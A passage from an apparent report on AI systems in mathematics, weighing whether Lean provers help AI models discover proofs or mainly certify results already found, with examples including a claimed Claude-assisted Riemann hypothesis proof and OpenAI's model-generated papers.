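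All four questions were answered quickly for a much larger proof later that month. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

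The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. A theorem that needs thousands of lines of new definitions would have been harder to certify this quickly, even with a much shorter proof.

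### Provers in discovery and in certification

The Navier–Stokes account implies that the discovery was made without the prover, which was then used to certify it. The Fermat run shows agents using a prover's feedback to organise a very long piece of work, but it gives no direct evidence about discovery because the argument already existed. Many of the 722 papers had no Lean code when OpenAI released them, so the model could evidently reach those results without a finished formal proof, though it may have used Lean on parts of them.

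Other reports from 2026 mostly describe using formal provers to check results that had already been found. In August, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved the problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the papers with its help, and the model then formalised each argument. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. That month, Anthropic reported a result by Claude related to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and a member of staff formalised it in Lean while two mathematicians studied the argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the hypothesis itself was later proved. It reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work.

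One reason for this order is that a search tries many approaches that fail, and formalising each of them would mean supplying every routine step of an argument that may soon be abandoned. In the Fermat run, the agents knew that the overall route worked, so a completed lemma was much more likely to be useful.

However, Anthropic also reports that Claude formalised many of its recent results while still developing the proofs, and that it appears to use the partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. This would make the prover part of the search. The report is the developer's impression, and it doesn't count the ideas that Lean helped to confirm or reject.

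The evidence that provers help with discovery is stronger for smaller problems. AlphaProof used Lean at every step of its search, and a basic loop between a model and Lean settled nine open Erdős problems. A prover may therefore be most useful for discovery when the problem already has a formal statement and a proof is short enough to attempt directly in Lean.

A direct test would run the same model on the same open problems twice with equal token budgets, once with Lean available during the search and once with only ordinary code. The roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model would be enough for this test, but the company has not published such a comparison.
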